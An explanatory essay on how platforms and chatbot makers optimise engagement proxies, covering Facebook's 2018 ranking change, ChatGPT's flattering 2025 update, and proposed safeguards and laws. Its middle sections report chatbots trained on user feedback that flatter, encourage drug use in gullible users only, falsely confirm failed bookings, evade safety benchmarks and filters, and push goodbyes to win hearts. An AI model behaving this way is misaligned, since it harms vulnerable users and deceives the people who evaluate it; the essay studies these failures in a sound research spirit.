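Suppose the appeal for blood donors gets 100 likes and five comments thanking the hospital, while the false post about the hospital selling its blood reserves gets 20 likes and 40 comments from people arguing about it. Before the multipliers, the appeal earns 250 points and the false post 1,220. The research that Facebook cited had found benefits when friends talked to each other, which is no reason to expect the same benefits from an argument under a public post.

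Publishers and politicians seem to have noticed what the new formula rewarded. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook in autumn 2018 that divisive posts were going viral while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled. One of its successes, a list of things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". The social media team of a Polish political party estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

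These people all had an interest in blaming the ranking. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign would rather not be blamed for it. But the complaints came from several countries, and Facebook's own data scientists also concluded that the heavy weight on reshared material made angry voices louder.

Figures from outside Facebook are less useful. According to Nieman Lab, the tracking company NewsWhip found divisive topics and "angry" reactions prominent on Facebook about 14 months after the change, but they might have become prominent without it. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages. The period measured began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the new ranking existed.

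The best causal evidence comes from Facebook's tests of a fix. One part of the formula ranked posts higher when people were likely to comment on or share them further down a chain of reshares. Early tests found that weakening this part for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. The evidence that the whole formula made politics angrier is weaker, because it comes mainly from what publishers and parties reported.

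### What Facebook's own tests could detect

The change worked by the company's commercial standards. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

The results for the announced goal were weaker. Comparisons with a holdout group found only 0.5 per cent more people at the highest level of satisfaction, and found no difference in wellbeing among the 100,000 people surveyed.

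Facebook did not detect harm to wellbeing either, but the test could not have picked up most of the harm that publishers described, because people in the holdout kept the old ranking but followed the same publishers and parties as everyone else. If the Polish party's posts became nastier, both groups saw nastier posts, and comparing the groups would miss most of the effect. This might explain why many users surveyed in summer 2018 thought their feeds had got worse, although the holdout test found slightly more users who were very satisfied. Or the change may have pleased some people and annoyed others.

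Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied publicly in 2021 that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is true, but the claim in the memos was only that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. In FOX Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson added that meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for people's wellbeing than the alternative. That may also be true, but it would support the change only if the new ranking produced much more of that engagement, and there is no sign in the survey of 100,000 people that it produced enough to matter.

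Facebook also judged proposed fixes by their effect on the points total. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the fix for civic and health posts to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with meaningful social interactions, as the formula measured them. Because comments and shares made up most of that score, a fix for posts that attracted too many of them could be rejected for lowering it.

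In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had outweighed the benefits. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal description of a 2021 change after which these predictions no longer raised civic posts in the ranking. Two other platforms at their workshop had also changed how they ranked civic and health content.

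### ChatGPT's flattering update

The next few cases concern chatbot replies, not posts. A feed chooses among things people have already written, while a chatbot writes something new for one person. But chatbot companies also can't observe whether a reply did someone good, and they too use people's reactions as a proxy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals measure things such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users, and their weights work much like those in a feed's value model. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

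The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

When OpenAI tested the update before release, the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. None of the tests the company required before a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

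The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that people in the test were also more likely to come back to the flattering version every day. Return visits are usually better evidence of value than quick reactions, but here both favoured the flattering model. Choosing a rating because it predicts return visits, as Meta's researchers did in *Retentive Relevance*, would not have exposed the problem.

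In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should help with people who tire of flattery, as many of ChatGPT's most vocal users did within a weekend, but it would help less with people who come to depend on flattery.

The evidence that the thumbs ratings caused the flattery is fairly good but incomplete. OpenAI says that the update combined several changes, including to memory, and that each may have contributed. It says that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the ratings "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that staff had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI appears not to have published a comparison of the update with and without the ratings. Sam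 Altman described "the last couple of" updates as too flattering, which included the March version that the company went back to, so the ratings probably made an existing problem worse.

Damage to people's lives is harder to trace to this one signal. The investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some of these cases happened outside the few days when the April update was available, and there was no comparison group. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use might have harmed them, or people who were already struggling might have used ChatGPT more.

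The model that replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 was less validating, and some users felt they had lost a friend. Attached users protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o altogether on 13 February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), although the company said only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Their attachment might mean that the model was good for them or that they had become dependent on it, and a satisfaction survey would not distinguish between the two.

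### Learning whom to flatter

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already produced more extreme behaviour in a laboratory. They repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained language model from Meta on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, which were played by other language models.

Users asked the chatbot for help with a personal problem, advice about trying something harmful, a political opinion or a travel booking. The booking system always failed, but users could not see the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot encouraged drug use in users who wanted encouragement, agreed with extreme political views, and told people that failed bookings had succeeded.

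In the first set of experiments, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The researchers then divided the users with personal problems into two groups. Background notes described a few as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent, and only the first group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that group made up just 2 per cent of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the notes did not mention gullibility, as long as something in them distinguished the groups.

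Invented numbers show why so small a group is enough.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Easily swayed users who approve (2%) | Other users who approve (98%) | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 30% | 80% | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the easily swayed | 90% | 80% | 80.2% |

Encouraging everyone would sharply lower the score, so training quickly steers the model away from it. Encouraging only the easily swayed raises approval by 1.2 percentage points without lowering it among other users, who never see those replies. It is also hard to notice. An inspector who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13 per cent chance of seeing none that involve an easily swayed user.

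Published benchmarks for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the problem too, as the harmful models scored no worse on them than the original. When only 2 per cent of users were easily swayed, the scores did not differ. The models that wrote out their reasoning before replying nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

Neither of the two main remedies worked reliably. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even at 75 per cent of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

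The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped. The filter caught many of the bad conversations about personal problems and politics, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to recognise as manipulation. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

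Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad replies. The experiments therefore show what training can do with such feedback, but not how many real people give it. The researchers call their set-up for advice about harmful actions unrealistic. They argue that training can go wrong even if only a small minority of users give such feedback, and the 2 per cent result supports this for conversations about personal problems.

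### Hearts from real users

Meta later trained a chatbot using the heart emojis that people attach to replies from its assistant, Meta AI (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, but the signal looked promising. New users who gave hearts more often were more likely to be active in their second week. Predictions from a model trained to predict hearts also had a correlation of 0.95 with how often people gave them to ten earlier versions of the assistant. None of those versions had been trained directly on hearts.

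The researchers then trained three versions, varying only the weight on predicted hearts, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so in the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Training therefore rewarded goodbyes as if they made conversations pleasant, and the most heavily trained version started saying goodbye to people who had not finished talking. Han and colleagues report no visible gaming in the version trained with the lower weight, but it also said "bye" nearly three times as often as the original, and both trained versions asked about half as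 many follow-up questions.

The goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts, though. If replies containing "bye" still earned hearts at twice the average rate, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Most of the increase probably came from a more cheerful tone. Some users may have been better off with a warmer assistant, but the helpfulness score fell, and the model that predicted hearts was poor at telling true replies from false ones. The helpfulness score only predicts what trained raters would prefer, so the experiment doesn't settle whether users gained or lost overall.

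*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's goal was engagement itself, so the work provides no evidence about wellbeing. But engagement can be measured, so we can check whether the proxy tracked the goal.

Seven of the eight chatbot versions that Meta released to the public between August 2024 and April 2025 increased engagement. The exception was version 12, which reduced the depth of engagement by 2.9 per cent. Meta's scoring model had rated its replies higher in 70.7 per cent of comparisons drawn from users' conversations, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent. In comparisons drawn from internal conversations, it won only 43.7 per cent of the time, so there was a warning sign before launch. Meta now aims to keep the share won on users' conversations below 65 per cent.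 Later versions did better, although they also differed in other ways, such as using fewer emojis.

Nie and colleagues also decided against training their chatbots directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common, and seldom gave one for a useful clarifying question. A model trained to maximise these ratings would learn to flatter people and to answer at length before finding out what they wanted.

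### From replies to posts

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to feeds, because a feed can only choose from posts people have already published and can't write a flattering message to one viewer. But it makes separate predictions for each viewer, so it could learn to show quack cures only to people who welcome them, and an audit of average users could miss this. People also react to posts for reasons that have little to do with how much good the posts did them, just as they give heart reactions to goodbye messages.

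Approval signals can also help. Two tests described earlier, each lasting about two weeks, added predicted survey answers to the ranking. One reduced views of misinformation, and the other reduced complaints. The survey prediction was one of many terms in each ranking, and the tests were probably too short for creators to change what they made.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) looked at what might happen once creators do respond. The researchers trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to write social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated readers with different personalities chose between pairs of posts, and the models learned from the winning posts and from the readers' comments on both. The researchers then used another language model to check new posts for false information and encouragement of harmful behaviour.

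| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against the untrained version | – | 57.5% | – | 52.4% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation highlighted in the paper's summary is the result for Qwen. Llama's posts also became more popular, but their disinformation fell by 28.9 per cent. So training on an audience's approval does not always make posts less truthful, and two models are too few to show how often it does. Encouragement of harmful behaviour rose for both models, but from a low level. Both were instructed to stay truthful throughout, yet some of Qwen's posts inflated the number of deaths reported in an article. Qwen learned such behaviour in a single pass through about a thousand articles, whereas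 publishers on Facebook had to watch their own traffic to work out what the new ranking rewarded.

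## How can a platform use a proxy without being misled by it?

A platform can steer with one measure and check with another. It uses the steering measure, such as a predicted survey answer, to help choose posts, then tests whether those choices did any good with a checking measure that played no part in them. Facebook and OpenAI both needed a check of this kind, using a measure that their system was not already raising. In 2020 Facebook judged fixes to its ranking partly by the points total that had caused the problem, and in 2025 OpenAI released a flattering chatbot because the people who tested it liked it.

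### When the two measures disagree

Suppose a video platform ranks partly by predicted answers to "Was this worth your time?" It randomly assigns users to four groups and gives that prediction a different weight in each. Six months later it emails people in each group to ask whether anything they learned on the app in the past month has turned out to be useful. The platform doesn't train any model on the emailed answers. In each group, 10,000 people reply.

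| Weight on the prediction | Videos rated "worth your time" (steering) | People who learned something useful (checking) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 32% |
| 2 | 66% | 31% |
| 4 | 67% | 27% |

Between a weight of 0 and a weight of 4, the steering measure rises by 7 points and the checking measure falls by 3. With this many replies, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 1.3 points between two groups, so the fall is probably real. The platform should conclude that at a weight of 4, better ratings no longer indicate more useful videos, and it should not launch that version. Calling the results mixed and averaging them would be a mistake, because the ranking was built to raise the ratings and could do so by finding overrated videos as well as good ones.

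Dropping the survey question would also be a mistake, because both measures rose at a weight of 1. A platform that tested only weights of 0 and 4 would have missed this.

The fall may also be harmless, if people swapped repair videos for comedy and are happy with the change, which a question about usefulness can't detect. The platform could check which videos gained viewers and also ask about something else, such as regret. If comedy gained viewers and regret did not rise, the checking measure was too narrow, but if the viewers went to confident health tips, the ratings were probably wrong.

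A checking measure is more useful the less error it shares with the steering measure. Suppose a change does viewers no good but raises the steering measure by 0.1 SD, all of it error. A checking measure that shares none of that error will not change. If half of the error carries over, the checking measure will rise by 0.05 SD and seem to confirm the benefit. Return visits failed as a check on ChatGPT's ratings because flattery raised both. Facebook had a better check in 2020, when it steered by "worth your time" answers and looked at views of misinformation.

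A checking measure also becomes less reliable the more often it is used to decide launches. If engineers try 200 changes that do nothing and launch every one that produces a statistically significant rise in the measure, about five will pass by luck. So the company should use a different measure to judge the year's work. That means paying for surveys that its engineers aren't allowed to train on and can seldom consult.

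It also matters which posts the platform checks. Cunningham and colleagues warn that posts people have already seen are a poor guide to how engagement and quality are related. Imagine that half of all posts are engaging and half are accurate, with no connection between the two, and that the feed shows any post that is either or both. Half of the engaging posts in the feed will be accurate, but all of the dull ones will be, because a dull post only gets in if it is accurate. An analyst looking at the feed would wrongly conclude that engaging posts in general are less likely to be accurate. To avoid this, a platform can show a few randomly chosen posts and study those, though this makes the feed slightly worse.

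### Waiting a year, and asking the people who left

A long holdout is the best-supported of these safeguards. Facebook's test of a feed with fewer quality terms and YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos both had early results that later reversed, so a company that looked only at the first few weeks would have chosen wrongly.

Holdouts can also make broad surveys useful. If a platform with 100 million users keeps 1 per cent of them on the old ranking and one in twenty answers a survey, it gets 50,000 answers. Comparing these with a much larger sample from everyone else gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of

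2.8 / √50,000 = 0.013 SD

That is small enough to detect the effect a year of changes might have on wellbeing. On a platform with 100,000 users, the same method yields 50 answers and could reliably detect only differences of 0.4 SD or more, which is larger than the average effect of psychological treatment. Small platforms would have to pool their evidence or rely on narrower questions.

A holdout has drawbacks, but they are bearable. Engineers have to keep an old system running, and if the new ranking is better, a million people go without it for a year. The holdout measures the combined effect of every change launched in that time, so if wellbeing falls, it can't identify which change was responsible. It also can't detect harm that reaches both groups, such as when a political party writes nastier posts that people in both groups see.

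A survey at the end of the year should include people who have quit the platform. Suppose 1,000 people start on each ranking. On the old one, 900 are still active after a year and 585 of them (65 per cent) are satisfied. On the new one, 800 are still active and 544 of them (68 per cent) are satisfied. A survey of active users would favour the new ranking by 3 points. But of those who left, 40 out of 100 were satisfied with the old ranking and 60 out of 200 with the new one. Counting everyone who started, the old ranking does better, with 62.5 per cent satisfied compared with 60.4 per cent on the new one.

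The evidence for this safeguard is mostly arithmetic, plus the voice assistant study described earlier. No company that runs a feed appears to have published a survey of its former users alongside a holdout test. Surveying former users is expensive. If they answer a fifth as often as active users, the platform has to invite five times as many to get the same number of responses. Some will also have asked the company to delete their contact details. Drawing a new sample for each survey also helps, since people who answer every survey are probably unusually loyal.

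### Limits and minimum levels

The table of weights suggests that a platform should stop increasing a proxy's weight once the checking measure stops rising. In that example, the platform would choose a weight of 1 or 2, and the data don't show which is better. A weight of 1 is safer because it relies less on the prediction.

A platform can also cap individual scores, as Meta did when it tested the question about returning for more. Every video above a certain predicted score got the same boost, so an extreme score brought no extra advantage. This protects a feed against rare, enormous errors, which can make the highest-scoring videos worse than the merely good ones. If errors are modest, though, the cap discards useful information about which videos are best. A platform seldom knows which kind of error it faces, so it would have to compare capped and uncapped versions on the checking measure.

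Minimum levels protect qualities that a score leaves out. In the earlier example of a feed with four qualities, the total value ended at 14.14 because the two omitted qualities fell to zero. If the platform keeps both of those at 4 or above, the total ends at 19.7. With a minimum of 6, it ends at 19.5. Nobody knows the right level, but the minimum doesn't have to be set very accurately to prevent most of the damage.

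The platform still has to measure the omitted qualities at least roughly, and rough measures cause false alarms. If ten independent measures each have a 5 per cent chance of seeming to fall below their minimum when nothing is wrong, a harmless change has about a 40 per cent chance of causing at least one false alarm. Engineers will then want to loosen the rules. Choosing the minimums is also a moral decision, because it determines how much harm to the community the platform will accept in exchange for more revenue. Facebook was in effect already enforcing a minimum number of visits when it rejected the first version of its "bad for the world" demotion.

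### Letting people choose for themselves

All of these safeguards help a platform cope with guessing what is good for people. The platform could instead give users controls and follow their choices.

Few people use the controls that platforms give them over ranking. Most platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said that at most a few per cent of users touch any control other than following accounts. On Twitter, between 1 and 10 per cent opted out of the ranked feed. One platform increased the use of its controls up to tenfold with prompts and more visible buttons, but even after such an increase, use can still be low.

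Defaults affect people's settings far more than optional controls do. A 2021 Meta document quoted in a court case brought by Massachusetts reports that only 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. If the two groups were otherwise alike, under 1 per cent cared enough to hide the counts, 65 per cent cared enough to bring them back, and about a third kept whatever they were given. Low uptake of a control is therefore weak evidence that people are happy with the default. But the 65 per cent who brought the counts back show that people will change a default they dislike, at least when the change is easy.

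A platform can learn from the people who use its controls and improve ranking for those who never do. Facebook found in 2022 that people gave about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. It trained a model on light negative feedback, such as tapping the X in the corner of a post, to predict which posts a person would dislike, and used the predictions in ranking. "Worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3 per cent, ratings for helping people understand political issues by 3.9 per cent, and ratings for leading to useful political discussion by 4.3 per cent. "Viral inflammatory content" became 8 to 10 per cent less common. The fall in inflammatory content is the most persuasive result, because the others are still viewers' immediate opinions.

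Once negative feedback affects what others see, people have a reason to misuse it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Twitter users reported tweets and accounts to help themselves or a cause. Suppose 300 opponents of a hospital merger each file ten reports against an accurate post about it, while 40 unconnected people each report a scam once. A simple count gives 3,000 reports against the accurate post and 40 against the scam. Counting each person once reduces the 3,000 to 300, still far more than 40. If moderators have upheld 5 per cent of the first group's past reports and 60 per cent of the second group's, weighting by that record gives the scam a higher score than the accurate post, 24 to 15.

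Some platforms have tried caps and trust scores of this kind. The scores depend on the moderators' judgement, so people who persistently and rightly disagree with the moderators lose influence. LinkedIn uses reports to decide which posts human reviewers should look at first, so a false report mainly wastes a reviewer's time.

### Feeds described in plain words

Language models can also give people control by letting them describe the feed they want in ordinary sentences. *BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) presents a system built for Bluesky that does this. A user might ask for thoughtful posts from experts on climate policy, and a language model turns that description into a list of possible sources and rules for what to include or leave out. The system then collects posts, uses a model to score each one against the user's wishes, and ranks them by relevance, recency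 and popularity, weighted by how much the user cares about each. Users can inspect and edit the settings at any time.

Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai in a study that lasted several weeks. They found new material, filtered out irrelevant and toxic posts, and felt more in control. They could also ask for what they intended to read, regardless of what they tended to click on. But building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some found it a strain. They also wanted to see more of how the system worked before trusting it. Their comments suggested a mix of feeds that users describe and ordinary engagement ranking.

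A test with fifteen volunteers can show that such a feed is usable, but not how many people would use one or whether it would improve their lives. People at the industry workshop shared this hope for language models, but also worried that users who won't change a setting may not write a paragraph either. Someone would still have to choose a default feed for everyone else.

Even perfect controls would have the same gaps as surveys of viewers. People can't filter out false advice that they don't recognise as false, and nothing stops them from asking for posts that harm others.

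Platforms also decide which preferences people can express. When Instagram extended its personalisation controls to its main feed in June 2026, people could not use them to ask for more posts from accounts they followed, according to *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026).

### Why a platform may not want a better measure

Suppose an app earns $50 billion a year from advertising, in proportion to visits. A change that does users good but reduces visits by 0.5 per cent would lose the app $250 million a year, and the benefit to users would not appear in its accounts.

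Some improvements eventually pay for themselves, as YouTube's did. A company that misses these is only being short-sighted, and longer tests should be enough to persuade it to adopt them. But *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in use, and investors reward companies for delivering large audiences to advertisers. A manager whose bonus depends on this half-year's results has little reason to wait two years for a test to finish.

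Other improvements never become profitable. Viewers who notice that a feed is doing them good have a reason to come back, so the changes that permanently reduce visits will often be ones that benefit viewers without their noticing, or that benefit somebody else. Better measurement won't persuade a company to make these changes. That would take principles, pressure from advertisers or the public, or a law.

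### The Knight-Georgetown proposals

*Better Feeds* is the work of an expert group that the Knight-Georgetown Institute convened. Several of its members, including Stray, also wrote the workshop paper, so the two are not independent authorities. The group rejects the choice between today's feeds and chronological ones, and proposes rules in three areas:

- *Disclosure.* Platforms would publish their ranking weights and input data, their measures of long-term value to users, and the measures by which they judge product teams.
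- *Choices and defaults.* Platforms would offer several rankings, at least one of them designed for long-term value, and honour people's stated preferences. Minors would get a ranking designed for long-term value by default, or one without personalisation if the platform does not know enough about what benefits them.
- *Holdouts.* Platforms would continuously run holdout experiments of at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them.

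For countries outside the United States, the group would extend the long-term default to all users and require platforms to measure harm to groups at particular risk. It would also have platforms publish samples of the most-viewed public posts. These samples would help outsiders look for effects on society, which "long-term user value" leaves out.

Of the three, holdouts have the best evidence, and an audit would mean that a company isn't the only judge of its own results. The main objection is that holdouts would be of little use on small platforms, as the calculation above showed, and would miss what happens when creators adapt. A rule could exempt platforms below a certain size and require large ones to publish samples of posts as well.

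Publishing the weights has a more direct drawback, since spammers can read them. The rumour about reports cancelling likes on X suggests that ordinary readers can easily misunderstand them. Publishing the measures used to judge teams seems more useful and less risky. A regulator or journalist learns a good deal from knowing that a team's target is daily visits, while a spammer gains little.

The default for minors is the hardest to judge. One argument for it is that few people change settings, and young users rarely do, according to Meta documents from 2022 cited in the Massachusetts case. But a platform has to find out who is a minor, which may mean collecting more data about everyone. Someone also has to decide how much evidence of "long-term value" is enough. If the standard is strict, most platforms would fail it today and would have to give teenagers a feed without personalisation. Moehring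 and colleagues themselves warn that the most familiar feed of that kind, the chronological one, rewards spam-like behaviour.

American law is another obstacle. States introduced more than 75 bills on social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024 and passed more than a dozen. Opponents challenged many of those laws in court.

### Australia's law and Instagram's reply

Australia has proposed a simpler rule. In *My feed, My Way*, Prime Minister Albanese and Communications Minister Wells announced draft legislation in September 2026 that would make social media platforms notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed. People could keep personalised recommendations or see the friends and creators they follow. The choice would be for people over 16, since Australia already bars younger children from social media. The government took comments on the draft for two weeks (Australian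 Government, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, 2026).

*Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Parliament passed the bill on 25 November. The bill also requires platforms to assess and reduce risks of serious harm. *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (GeekRadar, 2026) adds that this wider duty takes effect after 12 months, with a maximum penalty of A$109.2 million or 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The bill gave the minister power to require platforms to offer the choice of feed, but the detailed rules were still out for consultation.

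The notification should reach many more people than a buried setting would. Still, most experts would have preferred recommendations to be off by default (Pearlman, 2026, *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*). In EducationHQ's *Digital Duty of Care a welcome step*, Caitlin McGrane of RMIT University compared the notification to cookie pop-ups, which give an "illusion of control". The like-count figures support the experts' belief that defaults matter, but they don't predict how people will respond when an app makes them choose. Since 2024, the European Union has required platforms to let people turn off profiling, and regulators there complain that platforms have not made it easy enough (Сизов, 2026, *Австралія запровадила нові правила вибору користувачів для алгоритмів соціальних мереж*).

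Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian reporters in September that without ranking, engagement can fall by as much as half and satisfaction drops sharply. He also said that companies, brands and publishers end up overwhelming a chronological feed. *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm* (Constantin, 2026) answers that the law's supporters want less engagement, so a fall in it is hardly an argument against the law.

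The claim about satisfaction would be a much better argument, but Mosseri appears to have offered no data for either claim. Published experiments found smaller falls in use, although none measured quite the same thing. Facebook's 2018 test of a mostly chronological feed had reduced time spent by 3 per cent after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. The longer tests described earlier found falls of between 10 and 38 per cent in time spent or posts seen. A collapse in satisfaction would be remarkable, because even Facebook's large ranking change in 2018 barely affected satisfaction. If Instagram has measured such a collapse, publishing the experiment would help its case.

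Mosseri's point about brands is stronger. A chronological feed favours accounts that post constantly, and on Twitter the chronological group saw a rate of "marginally abusive" posts about 8 per cent higher than other users did. But GeekRadar notes that the choice the government described covers only which accounts the posts come from, not their order. If the final rules do the same, Instagram could limit how many posts it shows from each brand, or keep its quality scores.

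The law is also narrow. An analysis of the draft by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) found little to suggest that the duty would in practice cover risks to elections, media freedom or democracy. A feed of friends may suit the person who chooses it without benefiting anyone else.

In December, Instagram began letting American teenagers opt out of its algorithm. Bell (2026), in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out*, attributes the change to Meta's multibillion-dollar settlement with state attorneys general. Comparing teenagers who opt out with those who don't would reveal little about the effects of opting out, because the two groups already differ. Randomly assigning people to a feed of followed accounts wouldn't be enough either, because it would measure the effect on many people who would never choose that feed.

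Australia's notifications offer a better opportunity if platforms send them in random order over several months. Suppose 20 per cent of notified users have switched to the feed of followed accounts, compared with 2 per cent of those still waiting, and the notified group scores 0.01 SD higher on a mood survey. If the notification affects mood only by getting people to switch, the average effect on the extra 18 per cent who switched is 0.01 / 0.18, or about 0.06 SD. Detecting the 0.01 SD difference between the groups would take about 157,000 answers per group, which a platform of Instagram's size could collect. Outside researchers may be able to check the result, because the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists data access schemes among the bill's provisions.
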